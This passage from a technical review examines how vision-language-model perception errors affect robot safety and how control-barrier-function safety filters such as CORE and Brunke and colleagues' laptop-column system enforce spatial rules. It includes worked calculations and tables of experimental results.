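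This makes sense if a model can steer around something without identifying it. The success rates in the table match those Hu and colleagues report for a drone, which can fly over a low barrier however the model labels it. The split might look different for their four-legged robot, which succeeded less often with every model. Naming an obstacle is also a different task from judging where it is, and Hu and colleagues warn against treating the four groups as causes.

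Nor is every failure dangerous. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's drone avoided collisions in 95% of runs, but it reached the goal in only 13%.

### How many failures could better perception remove?

SafetyALFRED allows the most direct estimate, because the researchers supplied a true description of the scene and changed nothing else. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to fix 66.9% of hazards from pictures and 39.9% with the description, so the description removed 40% of its failures. The same calculation for all four models gives:

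| Model | Failures to name removed | Failures to fix removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 40% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 62% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 34% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 35% | 5% |

These figures could be too high, because a written description can draw attention to a hazard as well as reveal it. They could also be too low, because long descriptions sometimes distracted the models. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B dealt with an open fridge in 41% of cases from pictures but in only 15% when given the description.

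The other studies give figures in or near this range. Perception errors made up 27% of the responses that Torres-Fonseca and colleagues sorted by hand. In VLAN, failures would have fallen by at most 12% if each model had succeeded as often with misnamed obstacles as with correctly named ones. SafeRelBench does not separate perception from planning, so it can't provide an estimate. The next section covers the breakdown of failures for Ravichandran and colleagues' robots, along with their method of enforcing rules.

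Better perception alone could probably remove 5% to 40% of the failures to act safely in agents that plan with a VLM. The share was larger for stronger models, presumably because they could make better use of correct information. It may be larger still for the newest models, but none of these studies gave them true scene data.

The estimate applies only when a VLM has to turn the spatial relation into a safe action. If a simple program stops the robot whenever a person is within a metre, that rule applies whatever the VLM plans, and most remaining failures will come from wrong or late measurements.

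## How can a spatial rule be enforced when perception may be wrong?

A simple program can correct a command that would take a robot into a forbidden region far faster than a VLM can answer a question. Many researchers therefore put a safety filter between the planner and the motors. The filter changes each command only as much as needed to keep the robot in the safe set, which contains the states that obey the rule. It works with any planner, including a VLM or a person with a joystick, but it enforces only the region that the perception system supplies.

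### A barrier function in one dimension

Most of these filters use a barrier function h, a function of the robot's state that is non-negative where the state is safe and negative where it is not. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard condition on a command:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is how fast h changes under the command, and α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. Well inside the safe set, h may fall quickly, but at the edge it may not fall at all. A robot that starts in the safe set and always meets the condition therefore never leaves it. If the planner asks for the command u₀, the filter sends the command u that solves

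minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Suppose a robot drives straight towards a person who is standing still, and must stay at least 1 m away. Then h is the gap minus 1 m, the same form that *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) uses for robot arms. If u is the robot's speed towards the person, h falls at exactly that speed. With α(h) = αh, the condition becomes u ≤ αh. The planner asks for 0.5 m/s throughout:

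| Gap | h | Speed sent, α = 1 per second | Speed sent, α = 0.25 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 m | 1.00 m | 0.50 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| 1.50 m | 0.50 m | 0.50 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
| 1.20 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| 1.05 m | 0.05 m | 0.05 m/s | 0.01 m/s |
| 1.00 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A smaller α makes the robot slow down earlier, so designers can use it to set how cautious the robot is.

If the person instead walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s when the gap is 1.50 m, the condition for α = 1 becomes u ≤ 0.5 − 1.6, so the robot must back away at 1.1 m/s or more. If a wall behind the robot prevents this, no command satisfies the condition.

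The filter also needs the true gap, and the previous section showed how an overestimate can hide a violation. Dean and colleagues tighten the condition to allow for such errors. In this example, if the error never exceeds ε, the limit becomes u ≤ α(h − ε). With ε = 0.15 m, the robot stops at an estimated 1.15 m, so the true gap is between 1.00 and 1.30 m. They proved that this kind of filter is safe for any error within the bound and demonstrated it on a simulated Segway. But no value of ε helps if the camera misses the person altogether.

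### The space above a laptop

In a 2025 robotics journal paper, Brunke and colleagues used barrier functions to enforce rule (a). Their system turns the space above a laptop into a column that a gripper holding a cup of water may not enter. To determine whether the column is needed, the system first combines 50 to 200 depth-camera images into a 3D map and labels the objects. GPT-4o then takes the held object, one object in the scene and one of 12 relations, such as "above", "under" or "around", and outputs whether that combination is unsafe. For a cup of water and a laptop, it returns the pair (laptop, above).

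GPT-4o contributes general knowledge about water and electronics, and the map supplies the positions, so GPT-4o never has to judge where the laptop is in a picture. This avoids much of the weakness in spatial perception that earlier sections described.

The smooth surface around the column is a superquadric, a shape that can range from an ellipsoid to a rounded box. Its equation gives a number g that is 1 on the surface, less than 1 inside and more than 1 outside, so the barrier function is h = g − 1. An open laptop gets separate shapes for the keyboard and the screen. GPT-4o also decides whether the robot should approach an object cautiously, which lowers α, and whether it should keep the held object upright. The filter treats uprightness as a preference it can trade off, so it doesn't guarantee that the cup won't tilt.

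To test the filter, people steered a robot arm by remote control in three tabletop scenes, with 40 runs for each method. The table shows the average percentage of time steps with a constraint violation for some of the carried objects.

| Scene | Held object | No filter | Collision avoidance only | Full filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Cup of water | 70.4 | 65.0 | 0 |
| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59.4 | 41.9 | 0 |
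| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65.2 | 51.3 | 0 |
| Balloons and paper towel | Lit candle | 50.3 | 49.9 | 0 |
| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49.1 | 30.9 | 0 |

The zeros show that the filter, running 45 times a second, enforced the constraints the system had generated, but not that those constraints were complete. If the map had left out the laptop, carrying water over it would not have counted as a violation.

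Brunke and colleagues separately tested the constraints on a set of more than 50 with known answers. When GPT-4o evaluated one pair at a time, it found 99% of the true constraints, but only 60% of those it listed were correct. When it listed all the constraints at once, the figures were 78% and 29%. They had adjusted the prompt on a validation set until it was accurate enough, so the results may be worse in an unfamiliar kitchen. Unnecessary constraints are safer than missing ones, though they can force the robot to take detours.

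The filter also worked with learned control policies in a real kitchen, where it stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a spray can on a stove. In a small user study, people moved 132 bottles an hour with the filter and 120 without it. All the scenes stayed still except for the objects the robot moved.

### CORE: from an image to a command

Brunke and colleagues' robot needs a map before it starts. In February 2026, Ravichandran and colleagues introduced CORE (Contextual Safety Reasoning and Enforcement), for mobile robots in places they have never been. It works out the rules as the robot moves:

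1. A VLM, Gemma 3 27B, receives the camera image and general instructions about hazards. It outputs predicates such as AROUND(wet_floor_sign) and ON(floor), each marked safe or unsafe.
2. A segmentation model finds the pixels of each named object or surface.
3. Each predicate's operator turns those pixels into a region of the image. The safe region is everything marked safe minus everything marked unsafe.
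4. Depth measurements place these pixels on a floor map with 20 cm cells. A cell is safe if at least half of the points recorded in it are safe.
5. The barrier function h is the distance from the robot to the edge of the safe area, with a minus sign if the robot is outside. The filter corrects the planner's command every 0.1 s, with α(h) = 0.25h.

The operators in step 3 compute less than their names suggest:

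| Operator | What it selects |
|---|---|
| ON(floor) | The floor's own pixels |
| NEAR(desk) | The desk's own pixels, with the same code as ON |
| AROUND(person) | The person's pixels, widened with a 50-pixel kernel |
| BETWEEN(cone) | The convex hull of the cones' pixels |

NEAR adds no distance at all. It marks the desk as something to avoid hitting, whereas rules (d) and (e) need a zone measured in metres. AROUND does add a zone, but in pixels. A 50-pixel kernel normally adds about 25 pixels on each side. The real robot's camera has a focal length of 552 pixels, so for a person 3 m away, the sideways margin is

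25 × 3 / 552 ≈ 0.14 m

At 7 m it is 0.32 m, so the margin shrinks as the robot gets closer.

The added pixels also take the depth of whatever they show. Beside a person's shoulder, that may be a wall several metres behind, in which case the system marks the floor by the wall instead of beside the person. Below a warning sign, the pixels show the floor in front of it, and because the camera sees the floor at a shallow angle, the zone there can be much deeper than 14 cm. Enlarging the object on the floor map after step 4 would give a fixed margin in metres.

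### How CORE performed

The simulated tests took place in a warehouse, a hospital and an outdoor residential area. In half of the 60 runs, the planner tried to do something dangerous, such as driving past a line of cones or close to a forklift. The other half were harmless, and the filter had to let the robot finish. All figures are percentages of runs that succeeded.

| System | All runs | Harmless | Dangerous |
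|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied in advance | 98.3 | 100 | 96.6 |
| CORE | 95.0 | 96.6 | 93.3 |
| Rules written without seeing the scene | 55.0 | 93.3 | 16.6 |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 50.0 | 100 | 0 |

The last two totals are less impressive than they look, because a filter that never intervened would also score 50%. CORE failed in three runs. In two, the VLM missed a rule at an important moment, and in the third, noise in the depth measurements produced a false obstacle.

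In one of these misses, in the hospital, the VLM listed a bin and a table as obstacles and the floor as safe, but overlooked a wet floor sign visible in the picture. Because the sign had no predicate, it had no buffer around it, and ON(floor) marked the floor there as safe.

On a real Spot robot in a laboratory, CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 runs (86.6%), while obstacle avoidance alone again scored 50%. With so few runs, CORE's true success rate could be from about 70% to 95%. In one of the four failures, the VLM set a rule that was too strict. The other three were grounding errors, in which the system put a constraint in the wrong place or misidentified something.

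The VLM's delay matters too. Gemma took 4.1 s per answer on average, and the robot's maximum speed was 0.35 m/s, so in that time it could travel

4.1 × 0.35 ≈ 1.4 m

Grounding the answer takes another 0.75 s on average, which brings the distance to about 1.7 m. The filter keeps running during this time, but with an old map. The faster Gemma 3 12B answered in 2.2 s but predicted only 67% of the unsafe regions correctly in a test on 100 images, compared with 85% for the larger model.

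### CORE's theorem and its assumptions

Ravichandran and colleagues also prove a limit on the probability that the robot ever enters an unsafe region it hasn't detected. Let r be the distance to the nearest such region. The proof follows the quantity c/(r + ℓ), where c and ℓ are positive constants. This is small when the region is far away and reaches c/ℓ when the robot enters it. The theorem requires the robot to make enough observations to keep the expected value of this quantity at or below

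c(δ − γ)/ℓ

The probability of ever entering an undetected unsafe region is then at most δ. The term γ is the share of situations in which the VLM may be too unreliable for the calculation, and the proof counts all of these as failures.

In the published example, c = 1, ℓ = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0. Entering the region corresponds to a value of 10, and the robot must keep the expected value at or below 1. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity whose expected value never grows has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching ten times its starting value. The robot therefore has at least a 90% chance of staying out of the region.

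The guarantee depends on how often the VLM detects a hazard. Ravichandran and colleagues lowered the 85% rate from the test on 100 images to 75% to allow for the small sample. But the images came from their own experimental setup, so the rate might be lower in the new buildings where CORE is meant to work.

It also depends on the VLM getting several independent chances to detect the hazard. The calculation assumes a delay of about 3 s, which allows three looks while the robot travels 4 m. At 4.1 s there is time for only two. The table shows the probability of missing the hazard on every look if the VLM has a 75% chance of detecting it each time.

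| Looks | Independent misses | A miss always repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 25% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 25% |

Two independent looks would still meet the 10% target, so the longer delay matters less than whether a miss on one look recurs on the next. The previous section gave reasons to expect that it often does.

Ravichandran and colleagues include γ partly to deal with this problem. In the main text they assign it a third of the allowed risk, but in the appendix calculation they set it to zero, which they call "not conservative". They add that if the VLM always failed in a quarter of contexts, the guarantee would fall to 75%.

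The distances in the calculation also differ from those in the real system. In the calculation, the three looks are about 4 m, 2.7 m and 1.3 m from the hazard. The system discards measurements closer than 3 m, because nearby objects block the view, and those beyond 7 m, because depth estimates get worse. The calculation could still apply if its 4 m were the stretch from 7 m down to 3 m, but the robot would not register a person who stepped out of a doorway 2 m ahead.

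The filter's guarantee assumes that a map update never turns the robot's current position from safe to unsafe. The system must therefore recognise every hazard before the robot reaches it. In the simulated failures caused by missed rules, the VLM identified the right rule too late to prevent the unsafe behaviour.

CORE stopped 28 of the 30 dangerous plans in simulation and 13 of the 15 on the real robot. These results are compatible with a 90% guarantee, but the samples are too small to confirm it.

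### Rules that people give in words

A user may know about dangers that a VLM can't see, such as a loose cable under a desk. Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, built a filter for mobile robots that lets users add rules about such dangers during operation. GPT-4o translates each instruction into a short template that gives the type of constraint, the object, a distance and speed limits. A segmentation model finds the object, and the filter simulates possible movements over the next few steps. If the planner's command would leave too small a safety margin, the filter chooses a safer command.

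They ran each instruction five times in simulated homes and gardens:

| Instruction | Reached the goal safely | Obeyed the instruction | Obeyed, with obstacle avoidance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not go beneath something | 92% | 100% | 80% |
| Keep a distance | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Slow down near something | 90% | 93% | 17% |
| Several of these combined | 73% | 93% | 33% |
| Vague warnings, such as "be extra careful near stairs" | 60% | 100% | 0% |

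Unlike CORE's AROUND, the template can include a distance in metres, such as 0.25 m from a car. A person can also read and correct it before the robot moves. GPT-4o filled in the template correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. But the simulation gave the robot perfect position estimates and noise-free images, and the method does not formally guarantee that a safe command will still exist a few steps later. A real robot did obey an instruction not to go under a standing desk in a cluttered office.

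In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (August 2026), Tabbara, Yang and Sibai tried to do without the template and the map. They trained a single network that receives the camera images and a sentence such as "avoid the wine bottle". The network estimates the smallest safety margin the robot arm would have if it carried out the planned action and then acted as safely as possible. If the estimate is too low, the filter looks for a similar action with a higher estimated margin.

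The table compares a version that used camera images with one that received the objects' true positions. All figures are percentages from 50 simulated scenes per task.

| Task | Measure | No filter | Filter, images | Filter, true positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | Runs with a collision | 76 | 46 | 46 |
| | Task success | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Wiping a table | Runs with a collision | 84 | 72 | 48 |
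| | Dirt removed | 62 | 6 | 9 |

Using true positions did not reduce collisions in the pick-and-place task, so poor perception can't be the only cause of the remaining collisions there. True positions helped considerably in the wiping task. The filter did respond to the sentence's wording. In a separate pick-and-place test, the arm touched the forbidden object in 26% of runs and an object the sentence did not mention in 74%. With objects not seen in training, the figures were 52% and 60%, so most of the difference disappeared.

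The two systems' scores aren't directly comparable, since one controlled a mobile robot and the other an arm that had to work close to obstacles. But the older design is better suited to safety rules for now, because its rules are explicit and its errors are easier to trace. The learned filter may become useful for dangers that are hard to write as distances, such as an unstable stack, but training it for those would require a reliable way to label failures. Tabbara and colleagues tested VLMs as labellers, and the best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised only 56.4% of 250 failures in still images, while GPT-5.5 recognised 52.8%. The researchers used the simulator's true distances for training instead.

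### The cost of caution

A filter that keeps a robot safe can also stop it from doing its task. In the kitchen from the first section, the cup's destination is 6 cm from the laptop. If the designer widens the forbidden column by 15 cm to allow for position errors, the column will cover the destination, and the robot won't be able to finish the task by any route.

Even when a route exists, the filter may not find it. If the planner keeps commanding the robot to move the cup straight towards the column, the closest permitted command may be to stand still. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these stopping points, called undesired equilibria, and limit cycles, in which the robot repeats the same movement without reaching its goal. Tabbara and colleagues saw arms jitter in front of an obstacle without making progress. A planner that accounts for the column can avoid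 this by choosing a detour.

Uncertainty about what an object is creates a similar trade-off. A robot should keep farther from a person than from a sofa, but it may not know which it is seeing. *CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction, which gives each object a set of possible labels, sized so that the set contains the true label a chosen share of the time. If the set is {sofa, person}, the robot keeps the distance required for a person. This resembles a qualitative calculus that keeps {apart, touching} until it can rule one out.

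They compared this with simpler methods on 2,195 simulated search tasks in homes. A run ended if the robot came too close to something.

| Method | Task success | Runs ended by coming too close |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance only | 11.3% | 25.5% |
| Most likely label | 18.4% | 13.1% |
| Set of labels (CoSMO) | 13.8% | 9.8% |
| Same margin for everything | 8.7% | 8.9% |

Some caution reduced accidents and increased successes, because a robot that avoids accidents has more time to reach its goal. More caution reduced accidents further but also reduced successes. On a real four-legged robot, the most likely label was right only 58% of the time, while the set of labels contained the true one 90.7% of the time, just above the 90% target.

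That target is a long-run average, so the misses could all involve the same kind of object. It also applies only after a larger model or a person has told the robot about the type of hazard. Before that, the set may be empty, in which case the robot adds no extra distance. The first encounter with a new hazard therefore has the least protection. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies the same idea to actions, allowing one only if it is safe in every state the robot might be in.

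*Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) lets a VLM change only α in the safety filter. A small VLM scores how strongly the robot should yield in the current scene. The filter runs every 0.017 s without waiting for the VLM, which takes 0.158 s, and discards any score older than 1.8 s. Distance and speed set an upper limit on α, so a wrong score can't make the robot move less cautiously than that limit allows.

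In simulation, the robot passed a person with 0.405 m more clearance than it gave an object of the same size. Its path around the object was 1.4% longer than when it used geometry alone, compared with 5.0% longer when it was equally cautious around everything. However, the scores were crude, with a person scoring 0.51 and a hospital bed 0.55.

This design tolerates VLM errors because the distance sensors detect the person anyway. It wouldn't work for rule (a), since the air above a laptop contains nothing to detect. If the VLM misses that rule, obstacle avoidance alone won't stop the cup from passing over the laptop.

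### A correct proof about the wrong region

The mathematical guarantee is that h will not become negative, which protects the laptop only if h describes the right part of the kitchen. In the previous section's example, the map shows the laptop 30 cm too far back, so the forbidden column starts at y = 0.55 m. The cup travels along y = 0.35 m and extends to 0.39 m. The filter computes 16 cm of clearance and leaves the command unchanged, and the cup passes directly over the real laptop. The proof is still correct, because the cup never entered the region that the filter was protecting.

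Of the five mistakes in that section, a filter reliably prevents only the last, in which the plan ignores a correctly judged relation. A margin as large as the error would also have stopped the cup here, but it has the drawback already described. The filter can't compensate for a laptop missing from the map, or for a language model that doesn't list (laptop, above) as dangerous.

CORE's experiments fit this pattern. CORE failed in seven of its 90 runs, and each time the error was in the VLM's rules or their grounding. The filter enforced every region that the earlier steps had got right.
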